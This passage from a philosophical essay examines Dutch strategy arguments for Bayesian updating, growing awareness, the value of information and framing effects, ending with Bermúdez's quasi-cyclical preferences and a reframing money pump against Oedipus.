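Either way, she ends up with her share and 4 less in cash. If her later price were going to be too low, say 25, the trader would reverse the deal. She would buy a share for 40 on the same condition, sell it back for 25, and pay 3 for a bet that returns 15, losing 3 in either case. In general, she loses the gap between the two prices multiplied by her credence in the identity, so she is safe only if the two prices are equal.

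David Lewis devised this argument to defend Conditionalization. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version appeared only in 1999. Lewis's bets are on hypotheses, but we can treat the investor's shares as such bets. Suppose a share pays 400 if the company that issued it wins a certain contract, and nothing otherwise. The investor's price of 40 then reflects a credence of 0.10 that the company will win, conditional on Hesperus being Phosphorus. Under Conditionalization, her credence should be 0.10 when she learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A price of 60 means that her credence has risen to 0.15.

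Mahtani gives an example with the same structure. Fred, a science student, has a credence of 0.2 that his experiment will give a certain result. His credence in his favourite hypothesis conditional on that result is 0.7, but if he sees the result, he will get wildly excited and his credence in the hypothesis will be 0.9. A bookie can use bets that pay £1 to take £0.04 from him whether or not the experiment gives that result.

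### Doubts about Dutch strategies

The trader has to know today that she will go to 60. If she went to 25 instead, he would have paid 40 for a share that she would buy back only for 25, and he would also owe her 20 on the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bas van Fraassen made this point about Lewis's argument. No strategy is certain to work against someone who departs from Conditionalization without deciding in advance how she will do it. The trader can sometimes protect himself with a side bet on whether she will go to 60, but only if she has a definite credence that she will. The encyclopedia concludes that Lewis's argument is at most an argument against planning to update in some other way.

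An investor who plans ahead may avoid exploitation if she foresees the trader's offers. If she knows that tomorrow she would pay 60 for the share, she can refuse to sell it today for 40. The simple money pump had the same problem, and the same repair works here. Suppose she owns no shares, and the trader announces that if there is one company he will offer her a share for 55. She knows that she would accept. By her present valuation, she would be paying 55 for something worth 40, so the offer has an expected cost to her of 0.2·15 = 3. She therefore pays him 2 today never to make it, although she could have kept the 2 and turned him down tomorrow. As in Gustafsson's pumps, we have to assume that she can't bind herself today to refuse.

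David Christensen has a more basic objection. The bets in a Dutch strategy take place at different times, and he argues that disagreement between a person's attitudes at different times is not generally irrational. One investor might be willing to sell a share for 40 if there were one company, while another would pay 60 for it. A trader who deals with both can ensure that they lose money between them, but neither has made a mistake. On Christensen's view, an investor no more has to agree with her later self than with a stranger.

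One answer is that an agent with a fixed rule for updating has both attitudes now. Today the investor has a price of 40 on the supposition that the companies are the same, and a policy of paying 60 if she learns that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a kind of inconsistency, though a milder one than breaking the axioms of probability at a single time. The answer is good for agents with such a rule, but it doesn't apply to someone who has no policy and just changes her mind.

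Prices can also change because tastes change. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) distinguishes changes of preference that come from learning something from changes in what a person fundamentally wants, as when a child who hoped to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accounting. Suppose the trader were dealing in a painting, and the investor were going to like it more tomorrow. She could follow Conditionalization perfectly and still lose 4 to the same three offers, but growing fond of a painting is not irrational. So the loss alone does not show that she has learned badly. With the shares, we can rule out a change in taste as the explanation, because she cares only about what they pay.

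Forgetting raises a similar difficulty. In Mahtani's example, someone eating meatballs for dinner is certain that she is eating meatballs. A year later she has forgotten, and her credence that she had meatballs that evening is 0.1. Nothing she has learned since is evidence against having eaten them, so she has violated Conditionalization, yet she seems coherent. Mahtani considers a weaker rule, which applies only if the agent loses no evidence. Whether a Dutch strategy supports the original rule or the weaker one depends on what we let the bookie know about the agent. He could know what her credence would be if she learned E, or only what it would be if she learned E and forgot nothing. Mahtani leaves open which is right, and so whether Lewis's argument works.

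The distinction affects the investor. If the news took ten years to arrive, she might have forgotten the bad reports about Phosphorus that kept her conditional price down to 40. Her remaining evidence could then support a price of exactly 60.

Dutch strategy arguments also seem to prove too much. In 1984 van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection, according to which, on the supposition that your credence in H will later be r, your credence in H now should be r. Hardly anyone accepts this. Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He should not conclude now that he will be able to fly. Mahtani's character Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She suspects that she may be drunk by ten o'clock and have a credence of 0.9, but even on the supposition that she will, her credence now stays at 0.7. This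 is sensible, but a bookie can apparently take £0.04 from her with much the same bets that he used on Fred.

If the investor foresees her own excitement, her position is like Delia's. She is right not to treat her future price of 60 as a reason to raise today's estimate above 40. Any mistake will be in tomorrow's price, and we can't tell from a Dutch strategy which of two conflicting attitudes is at fault.

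Several philosophers have tried to reject the argument for Reflection and keep the one for Conditionalization. Briggs proposed a test to do this, but in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* Mahtani objects that it sets the standard for coherence too high and counts some cases of reasonable self-doubt as incoherent. Mahtani's own test, which reinterprets the words in the bets, counts Fred as incoherent but not Delia, because some of Delia's bets are about her own credences and "credence" might have meant something else. Rescorla rejects this test, arguing that people bet on what a sentence means, so what they would have won if it had meant something else is irrelevant.

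Rescorla prefers to say that the strategy against Delia fails because the bookie might misjudge her state of mind. He must make his last offer if and only if her credence at ten o'clock is 0.9. If he wrongly thinks it is still 0.7, he won't make the offer, and she may keep what she won on the earlier bets. Delia might also be wrong about her own credence. Rescorla mentions a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has persuaded himself that he isn't confident of it.

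Lewis's argument makes its own assumption of infallibility, that whatever the agent and the bookie come to believe is true. Suppose the registry can make mistakes, but the investor and the trader will both be certain of whatever it reports. We can work out the investor's gain from the three offers in each case, valuing a Hesperus share at 100 if there are really two companies and at 40 if there is one.

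| | Really one company | Really two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both become certain that there is one | −4 | +36 |
| Both become certain that there are two | +16 | −4 |

In the top right cell, the sale is void and she loses her 4 on the bet, but she then pays 60 for a second Hesperus share worth 100. In the bottom left cell, she sells a share for what it is worth, wins 16 on the bet, and never gets the offer to buy the share back. So she is certain to lose only if the registry is certain to be right.

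In *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, Rescorla repairs the argument. In the investor's case, the last offer is now made regardless of what the registry reports, and the purchase is void if there are really two companies. If she has become certain that there are two, she will accept, because she expects the purchase to be void and cost her nothing. She now loses 4 in all four cells. This removes one doubt about the argument for Conditionalization, though Rescorla leaves open whether the argument succeeds overall.

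The other doubts remain, but they matter less for the investor in the example than for people in general. She has a settled policy, she forgets nothing, and her tastes stay the same. Today she thinks a share would be worth 40 if there were one company, but she plans to pay 60 for it if she learns just that. We can criticise her for this without mentioning a trader.

### When the question never came up

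The criticism depends on her having a price of 40 for the case in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are one company. An investor who has never wondered whether they are has no such price. When the registry publishes the news, she may value her shares at 40, 60 or some other figure without contradicting anything she thought earlier.

The trader can't begin his strategy without changing the agent's situation. His first offer is to buy a share on condition that there is only one company, which raises the question of whether there is only one. She might then settle on a conditional price, in which case the earlier arguments apply to her, or she might refuse to deal until she has thought about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for Conditionalization does not show that anyone must have a credence about how she will respond to a piece of news.

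She can lose money when the news comes. If she buys a Hesperus share today for 100 and sells it tomorrow for 40, she loses 60. But a trader would have to know today what the registry will report to be sure of that loss.

Never having considered an identity is different from being certain that it is false. Someone who is certain that there are two companies has a credence of 0 that there is one. Conditionalization gives her no guidance either, because calculating p(H | E) would require dividing by zero. But she has an opinion about the identity, which the news shows to be wrong, while the investor who never considered it had no opinion to give up.

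Economists and philosophers study such cases as "growing awareness". In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe Bayesian learning as conservative because, roughly, we hold fixed every credence that the new information doesn't directly affect. Conditionalization makes this precise when we learn that a proposition we had already considered is true. Steele and Stefánsson ask whether anything similar applies when the proposition is new to us.

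The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. On their theory, becoming aware of new possibilities should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If A and B are old propositions with positive credence, and p⁺ is the agent's credence after her awareness has grown, then

p⁺(A) / p⁺(B) = p(A) / p(B)

In an earlier version of the paper, Karni and Vierø say that an agent may become aware of new acts, new consequences, or new links between acts and consequences. When she becomes aware of a new link, she takes seriously events she had treated as having no chance of happening. The investor's discovery fits this last case fairly well, because she had never considered that selling a Phosphorus share might mean giving up a Hesperus share.

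But the rule runs into trouble with her credences. Suppose again that a share pays 400 if its company wins the contract. At first she has a credence of 0.25 that Hesperus will win and 0.025 that Phosphorus will, a ratio of ten to one. It then occurs to her that they might be one company. She gives this a credence of 0.2, and thinks that such a company would have a 0.10 chance of winning. Her new credences should be

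Hesperus wins: 0.8·0.25 + 0.2·0.10 = 0.22

Phosphorus wins: 0.8·0.025 + 0.2·0.10 = 0.04

The ratio has fallen to 5.5 to one, so the credences behind her sensible prices of 88 and 16 violate the rule. The ratio falls because the new possibility adds the same 0.02 to both credences, which is a proportionally larger increase for the smaller one. To keep the old ratio, she would have to change her opinion of the two companies on the supposition that they are separate, and she has learned nothing that bears on that opinion.

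A defender could reply that we have compared the wrong propositions, because before the question came up, "Hesperus wins" tacitly meant that Hesperus, a company separate from Phosphorus, wins. Her new credence in that proposition is 0.8·0.25 = 0.20, and her new credence in the matching proposition about Phosphorus is 0.8·0.025 = 0.02, so the ratio is still ten to one. Whether she has broken the rule therefore depends on which of her new propositions we identify with her old ones, which is the problem of individuation again.

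Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from Mahtani's (2021) counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism. He divides the growth of awareness into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities she recognises, then extends her credences to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. According to a summary from Stockholm University, Steele and Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement but defend a more restricted version of it.

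When the registry confirms the identity, the investor also has to drop some possibilities she used to take seriously, such as Hesperus winning the contract and Phosphorus losing it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory so that a discovery can rule out old possibilities as well as add new ones.

These theories give less guidance about what she should prefer after her discovery. Karni and Vierø assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts she is considering, so it stays the same as her awareness grows. But Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, show that when the agent discovers new consequences, the theory permits any reversal of her preferences between the actions open to her. Suppose Oedipus has never wondered whether the queen could be his mother, and we count a marriage that is both to Jocasta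 and to his mother as a new consequence. The theory then permits him either to call off the wedding or to go ahead with it.

One might say that Oedipus forms a new preference rather than reversing an old one. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that if we don't require preferences to be complete, a person's preferences can change when they gain a missing comparison. On this view, Oedipus had no preference between staying single and marrying a Jocasta who is his mother until he learned the truth. Strohmaier and Messerli set such cases aside by assuming that each alternative has only one description, and they note that allowing several would complicate matters.

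We should be careful with this defence, because almost anyone could claim never to have considered some detail of an option. A man who backs out of a wedding because it falls on a Tuesday has probably never compared Tuesday weddings with staying single, but we would still suspect him of changing his mind. Oedipus has a better claim, because he had always wanted to avoid incest and had not seen that it was relevant.

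### What the answer is worth

The investor can avoid criticism by not thinking, which may seem odd. But not thinking also has a disadvantage, since knowing whether Hesperus is Phosphorus could help her decide what to buy.

Return to the investor with a credence of 0.2 in the identity, who values Hesperus at 88. Someone offers her a share for 70. If she buys it now, her expected gain is 88 − 70 = 18. If she can find out first whether there is one company, she will decline when there is, because the share is then worth only 40. She will buy when there are two and gain 30. Her expected gain is

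0.2·0 + 0.8·30 = 24

So it is worth paying up to 6 to find out, because she then avoids a 0.2 chance of losing 30.

The answer would be worth nothing if the price were 30, because she would buy the share whatever she learned. Its value peaks at 9.6, when the price is 88 and she is undecided about buying.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, in expectation, free information never makes a decision worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible answers to a question, and A₁ to Aₘ the acts that are available. The expected utility of learning the answer and then acting is on the left, and that of acting now is on the right:

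Σₖ p(Eₖ)·maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ p(Eₖ)·EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

On the left the agent picks the best act for each answer separately, while on the right she has to pick one act for all of them. She could ignore the answer and do what she would have done without it, so the left side can't be smaller. It is larger whenever no single act is best under every answer she thinks possible.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes in the United States. Suppose a government wants to maximise people's total net income and everyone lives in exactly one state. If it chooses the best tax regime for each state, the total can't be lower than under the best uniform regime, because no state's total is lower.

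Others reached the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved something similar in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage included a proof in a 1954 book. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 asked why we prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. In her example, a card lies face down. Described as a card just drawn from a full pack, it has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. But it also has a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct for its description. Someone who knows that the card just drawn is the marked card can use both pieces of information, and Hosiasson argued that this person can expect to do at least as well in a series of bets as someone who has only the first description.

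The theorem applies to identities as it does to any other facts, but only under several assumptions. The agent must give up nothing to get the information, including time and other opportunities, and getting it must not affect the events that her acts' success depends on. She must maximise expected utility and update by Conditionalization. Ahmed and Salow stress that she must also know beforehand that she will update in this way.

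The investor who would overreact to the news shows why this last condition matters. Suppose somebody offers her a Phosphorus share for 50. She values it at 16 and declines. But if she learned that there was only one company, she would value the share at 60 and buy it, paying 50 for something she now thinks would be worth only 40 in that case. The expected cost of finding out is 0.2·10 = 2, so she would pay up to 2 to stay ignorant. An investor who would value the share at 40 on learning the same news would decline whatever the answer was, and would have no reason to avoid finding out.

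Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who updates correctly. Imagine a clock with a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. If you glance at it, you can tell where the hand points only to within one position on either side. You can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or a similar ticket for even positions. Before looking, you should buy neither, since each has a 0.5 chance of paying. If you look and the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the ticket for even positions and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, and you can work this out in advance, so you would do better not to look.

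The example works only if you can have this evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", you could infer that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that such ignorance is possible. Ahmed and Salow reply that the issue is far from obvious, so the theorem is not the platitude it appears to be. The problem does not arise with a registry that prints "one company" or "two companies". But it could arise when we recognise people gradually, as we often do, from a voice or a way of walking, because we may not be able to say just what we have noticed.

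Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. The investor can do this without learning the answer. If she tells her broker to buy Hesperus at 70 only if it is a different company from Phosphorus, her expected gain is 24, the same as if she had found out for herself.

She needs a definite credence to do these calculations, and someone who has only just thought of an identity may not have one. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. An investor who has never thought of the question can't put a value on the answer, however much money it would save her.

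Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". More information can be worse if knowing it hurts, although Ahmed and Salow would then say that it isn't free. Before the wedding, the oracle's answer could still have led Oedipus to stay single, but in Sophocles's play he finds out years later. Jocasta works out the truth first and begs him to stop asking.

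## Preferences that still differ once the identity is known

In the play, the marriage horrifies Oedipus under any description once he knows who Jocasta is. But a different Oedipus could learn the truth before the wedding and still prefer marrying Jocasta to staying single, and staying single to marrying his mother (J ≻ S ≻ M), although he knows that J and M are one marriage. Ignorance would no longer excuse this ranking. His credence that the marriage would be incestuous is now 1, so the table that made sense of his earlier preferences assigns it a value of −1000, however he describes the bride.

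Most decision theorists would call this man irrational. Bermúdez thinks preferences like his can be rational, even in someone who knows all the relevant facts.

### The extensionality principle

Oedipus now seems to violate extensionality, the principle that the way someone describes an outcome should not affect how an agent ranks it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman usually call this principle invariance. Their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* ranks four assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they would be to give up. The easiest to give up is cancellation, a principle related to independence, on which an agent should ignore any state in which all its options have the same outcome. Counterexamples by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had already led several theorists to abandon it. Next is transitivity, which some theorists had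 also dropped, for instance to make room for regret. Third is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one option over another if it is better in some state and at least as good in all the others. Invariance is the hardest to give up, and Tversky and Kahneman report that every theorist accepts it.

They offer little argument for invariance. They point out that theorists rely on it without stating it, and that a change of form which leaves the outcomes alone should not affect the choice. Five years earlier, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) had compared descriptions to viewpoints. A new description should not reverse a preference, just as a new viewpoint should not reverse which of two mountains looks taller. This comparison assumes that an outcome has a value for an agent apart from every way of thinking about it, as a mountain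 has a height wherever anyone stands. Bermúdez denies that assumption, and it is not obviously true. A better argument is that people who violate invariance can end up violating dominance as well, and so choose something that is certain to be worse.

Tversky and Kahneman apply invariance to any two descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as descriptions of the same problem. Oedipus could not have worked out by reflection that Jocasta was his mother, so he did not violate the principle before he learned the truth. He violates it now because he knows who she is and his preferences still differ between the two descriptions. Invariance is also less demanding than Broome's requirement of indifference, which can forbid a preference even between outcomes that actually differ.

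### One choice under two descriptions

The best-known evidence that people violate invariance is the disease problem, which Mamou discusses. It offers a choice between a programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain and one that has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. Tversky and Kahneman gave the problem to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. They described the programmes to one group in terms of lives saved and to the other in terms of deaths.

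| Description | Students | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Each student saw only one description, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50 percent of such students would take the sure programme under the first description and the gamble under the second. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a shift in the same direction, about half as large.

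Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss makes less difference than the one before. Describing outcomes as people "saved" makes the reference point all 600 dying, so survivors are gains, while describing them as people who "die" makes it everyone living, so deaths are losses. As a simplified illustration, suppose that saving n people has value √n and losing n people has value −√n.

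Lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1 for the sure programme, and ⅓·√600 ≈ 8.2 for the gamble

Deaths: −√400 = −20 for the sure programme, and −⅔·√600 ≈ −16.3 for the gamble

People prefer the sure programme under the first description and the gamble under the second. If people valued lives in proportion to their number, they would value the two programmes equally under both descriptions, and the wording would have no effect.

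The disease problem does not show that anyone is worse off for answering as they do. Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles do. They asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing (B).
- Decision 2: a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing (D).

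In the first decision, 84 percent chose A, and in the second, 87 percent chose D. Adding the amounts gives the combined outcome of each pair of choices.

| | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chosen as two decisions | Chosen as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

B and C together are $10 better whatever happens, yet almost nobody chose both when the options were presented separately. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 people the combined options, all of them chose B and C. A version with real money produced a similar pattern.

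These students gave up money without noticing, like the investor who sold Phosphorus stock and bought it back as Hesperus stock. But she needed a fact from the companies registry to see the loss, while they only had to add $240 to two other numbers. They are closer to the investor who sold "a dozen shares" and bought back "twelve shares". We can fairly call their choices incoherent, even if the mistake is easy to make.

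A third experiment presented the same chances in two ways. In a two-stage game, players had a 75 percent chance of being eliminated at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would take a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. Of 85 people, 74 percent chose the sure $30. Over both stages, that option gives a 25 percent chance of $30, and the other gives a 20 percent chance (0.25 × 0.8) of $45. When another 81 people were offered those two gambles in a single stage, only 42 percent preferred the chance of $30. Tversky and Kahneman think the players of the two-stage game reasoned as if they had already reached the second stage, where the $30 looks certain.

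Experience does not seem to reduce the effect of wording. In the lung cancer study that Blume and colleagues discuss, the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or for business students with training in statistics than it was for patients.

Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, gives a different account of what changes in the disease problem. Everyone agrees that the best outcome is that all 600 survive, the next best is that 200 survive, and the worst is that nobody does. Chang treats the programmes as sets of these outcomes. The sure programme contains only "200 survive", while the gamble contains "600 survive" and "none survive". Comparing the sets requires a rule for "lifting" the ranking of outcomes to a ranking of sets. The sure programme wins if the rule compares their worst members, and the gamble wins if it compares their best. Chang suggests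 that talk of survival makes people look at the worst outcomes and talk of death makes them look at the best. He also proves that a change of rule cannot in general be reduced to a change in the ranking of outcomes.

If this account is right, the subjects in the disease problem value each outcome the same way under both descriptions and change only how they compare risks. The account can't explain the informed Oedipus, because his choice involves no risk. Each of his options has only one possible outcome, so comparing the best outcomes gives the same answer as comparing the worst, and the account implies that he has a single preference between the marriage and staying single.

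### Seeing that the descriptions match

Most of the people in these experiments seem to have missed the equivalence. Tversky and Kahneman report that people are very surprised to learn what their two choices in the paired gambles add up to. In their view, this is because we do not automatically put choices into a standard form, as we do with what we see. A white circle still looks round and white from the side in dim light, but we do not add option A to option D unless prompted. Bermúdez points out that people usually back away from their answers when shown that framing affected them, and that presenting both descriptions at once reduces the effect. So these experiments are poor evidence about agents who know that the two descriptions match.

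Knowing that two descriptions are of the same options does not always make them feel the same. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that people shown their conflicting answers to the disease problem are typically puzzled. Even after rereading it, they still want the sure programme when the question is about saving lives and the gamble when it is about deaths, but they also want to give the same answer to both. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a visual illusion, which can persist after we have measured the lines.

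In a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker, children could have one treat immediately or wait for a larger reward. Those told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, or of pretzels as little brown logs, waited 13 minutes on average. Those told to think of the treats as chewy or crunchy waited only 5. Presumably all the children knew the treats were still marshmallows or pretzels, so the experiment shows that a way of thinking can change what someone does without changing what they believe. It does not show that any child had both preferences at once, since each child thought about the treats in only one of the two ways.

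None of these people defends having two preferences. The puzzled subjects treat their conflict as a problem to solve, which supports extensionality, because they accept the principle even when they find it hard to follow. We have to turn to literature to find someone who sees the equivalence and stands by both preferences.

### Agamemnon's preferences

Bermúdez's main example, from work published in 2021 and 2022, is Agamemnon in Aeschylus's play. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but the goddess Artemis has stopped the wind, and a prophet tells him that only sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia will bring it back. As Bermúdez reads the story, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

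Bermúdez calls preferences quasi-cyclical when an agent prefers F1(o) to A and A to F2(o), while knowing that F1 and F2 frame the same outcome o. A frame here presents the outcome in a way that emphasizes certain features and evokes the feelings that go with them. The informed Oedipus has quasi-cyclical preferences because he knows that Jocasta is his mother, yet prefers marrying Jocasta (F1(o)) to staying single (A), and staying single to marrying his mother (F2(o)).

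Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, divides Bermúdez's argument into three steps. The first is that preferences range over framed outcomes, not over outcomes apart from any description. Bermúdez argues that nobody ever chooses among undescribed things. The second is that an agent can therefore rank one outcome in two places, much as someone can believe one thing of Hesperus and another of Phosphorus, except that the agent knows both frames are of the same outcome. The third is that such a ranking can be rational, because a preference is rational when it rests on a good reason, and reasons depend on frames. Agamemnon, for example, is vividly aware of his duty to the fleet and the goddess under one frame but barely notices it under the other, where he sees only his child.

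Bermúdez sums this up in three hypotheses: a frame affects a decision by making one of the decision's dimensions or values stand out; quasi-cyclical preferences tend to arise when a decision is too complex for the agent to bring it under a single value; and these preferences can be rational when a complex response to a complex situation is rational. He also requires that the frames not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. These requirements would exclude the Oedipus who thinks of marrying Jocasta as an innocent marriage, but not the one who thinks of it simply as marrying the queen.

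The philosopher Frederic Schick had defended a similar view since the early 1990s. He argued that what people do depends on how they understand their situation as well as on their beliefs and desires. One of his examples comes from George Orwell, who went to Spain during the civil war to shoot fascists but could not bring himself to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers. Orwell still believed that the man was on the other side. On Schick's view, he had come to see shooting him as something else, and someone may value one act differently under two such understandings. Orwell's case is easier to accept than Agamemnon's, though, because one understanding replaced the other and he acted on the new one.

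Bermúdez thinks quasi-cyclical preferences can also be useful. Suppose someone wants to keep to a fitness regime but prefers an extra hour in bed when the alarm goes off. If she thinks of getting up as resisting temptation, she may prefer it to staying in bed, although she still prefers staying in bed to getting up thought of only as exercise. By getting up, she takes the option she ranks highest.

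In another of Bermúdez's examples, a snowdrift traps two people in a car, and each can dig or stay inside. Thinking only of himself, one man would most like the other to dig alone, and next for both to dig. Then he notices that he prefers sharing the work to doing it all partly because sharing is fair, and that letting the other dig alone is just as unfair as digging alone himself. Thinking of the two of them as a team, he now ranks both digging first. Bermúdez concludes that the man prefers both digging, as "we" see it, to the other digging alone, and prefers the other digging alone to both digging, as "I" see it. But it seems simpler to say that the man has noticed that he cares about fairness and has changed his mind.

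### Whether the preferences form a cycle

An obvious objection is that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical after all. He prefers the sacrifice (o) to failing the fleet (A), and failing the fleet to the sacrifice. If he knows that there is only one sacrifice, he ought to put one name in both places, and the result is

o ≻ A ≻ o

In reply, Bermúdez rejects this substitution. If framed outcomes are the objects of preference, there are three of them, and F1(o) ≻ A ≻ F2(o) is an ordinary ranking. A cycle would also require preferring F2(o) to F1(o), which Agamemnon need not do.

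The reply works as a point of logic. We could assign the three framed outcomes the numbers 3, 2 and 1, as we did for Oedipus at the start. But the numbers don't help Agamemnon choose between sacrificing Iphigenia and refusing, because the sacrifice has both the highest number and the lowest. Bermúdez himself objects that an agent with cyclical preferences can never do what it most prefers, because there is always something it prefers more. Agamemnon's position looks much the same. If he goes ahead, there was something he preferred to murdering his daughter, and if he refuses, there was something he preferred to failing the fleet.

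Transitivity also requires Agamemnon to prefer following Artemis's will to murdering his daughter, and no choice could express this preference. Before Oedipus knew the truth, he could express his preference by choosing between the matchmaker's two contracts, but once he knows it, he can see that both lead to the same wedding. His preference for J over M is now like Maurice's preference between two ways of staying at home, which Maurice could have but never act on. When an agent learns the identity, he can no longer treat the two presentations as separate goods, so presentations lose their advantage over Maurice's outcomes.

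### Preferences, desires and aspects

Many critics accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that his preferences conflict. In the orthodox position, as Dohrn describes it, an agent's feelings, reasons and desires can depend on a frame, but the agent's preferences can't. Francesco Guala, for instance, says that Macbeth wishes to be king even if he has to kill Duncan, and may also wish not to kill Duncan even if he then can't be king. On Guala's view, Macbeth forms a preference only when he has settled the conflict between these wishes.

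In their commentary on Bermúdez, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that he confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Suppose that obeying Artemis and freeing the fleet is worth 6 to Agamemnon, his daughter's death is worth −9, and sending the fleet home is worth 0. If he considers only Artemis and the fleet, he prefers the sacrifice (6 against 0). If he considers only his daughter, he prefers to send the fleet home (0 against −9). But the sacrifice has both aspects, so its total worth is 6 − 9 = −3 and he should refuse. If the first aspect were worth 12, the total would be 3 and he should go ahead. Either way he has one preference between the outcomes, which would dissolve the puzzle. Weisel and Zultan accept that a frame can still affect behaviour by changing how someone perceives a particular aspect, when the effect does not break down into trade-offs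 like these.

The same analysis fits the woman with the alarm clock. Bermúdez says she may value having resisted temptation because it seems virtuous, or because it suggests she will resist next time. These are real features of getting up, but the plain description "exercise" leaves them out. If she counted them, she would simply prefer to get up.

Bermúdez answers that an agent cannot always add up reasons in this way. Some reasons have force only within a frame, so weighing them all together weakens them. He concludes that a rational agent can have more than one ranking, each as fully considered as it can be. Dohrn finds this unclear, because it could be a claim about psychology or about what we ought to do. If Agamemnon can't feel the pull of duty while he is thinking of his daughter, that is a fact about his powers of attention. To defend Agamemnon's two preferences, Bermúdez must also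 claim that a neutral weighing would give some reason less weight than it deserves.

Dohrn also objects that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Even if some reasons can affect preferences only through a frame, preferences might never have frames, in which case these reasons never affect them. If Macbeth could prefer sparing Duncan only when he thinks of it as doing his duty, and preferences are about unframed outcomes, it follows only that Macbeth doesn't prefer sparing Duncan, which fits what happens in the play.

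Dohrn proposes that if someone consciously, deliberately and voluntarily does one thing and not another, they do not prefer the other. By this standard, nobody with quasi-cyclical preferences could deliberately choose either option. It is also unclear what would show that someone has such preferences. Macbeth's killing of Duncan is evidence that he preferred to kill him. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that he also preferred to do his duty, but Macbeth may have changed his mind afterwards, or may have had a strong desire to do his duty but a stronger desire to kill Duncan.

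Bermúdez treats preferences as states of mind, not primarily as what choices reveal. Dohrn agrees, but thinks that something has to guide action and that preference is the best candidate. He admits that this assumes something Bermúdez denies, so his view is a rival account, not a refutation. He also reports a reply from Bermúdez that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way. This reply would protect the claim that such preferences exist, but it makes it harder to argue that people who act on them are rational.

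The critics have the better case about Oedipus. Each of Agamemnon's two frames draws attention to a weighty reason, and one can at least imagine that he can't see both reasons at once. The name "Jocasta" makes Oedipus think of his love for a particular woman, or the attractions of a throne, but it doesn't hide the fact that she is his mother. He can compare his love with his horror and judge which is greater.

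### The reframing pump

If Oedipus keeps both preferences, a trader may be able to exploit them. Suppose he starts single. The trader talks about Jocasta's charms and sells him a marriage contract for 1. The trader then reminds him that she is his mother, and Oedipus pays another 1 to get out of the contract.

| | What Oedipus has | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | he is single | 0 |
| After the first trade | a contract, which he thinks of as marrying Jocasta | −1 |
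| After the reminder | the same contract, which he thinks of as marrying his mother | −1 |
| After the second trade | he is single | −2 |

He is back where he started and 2 poorer, and the trader can begin again. The standard pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* takes three trades, but the reframing pump takes only two because the reminder replaces the third.

Unlike the trader in Hesperus and Phosphorus shares, this trader knows nothing that his customer does not. Oedipus loses 2 on these trades in every situation consistent with what he knows.

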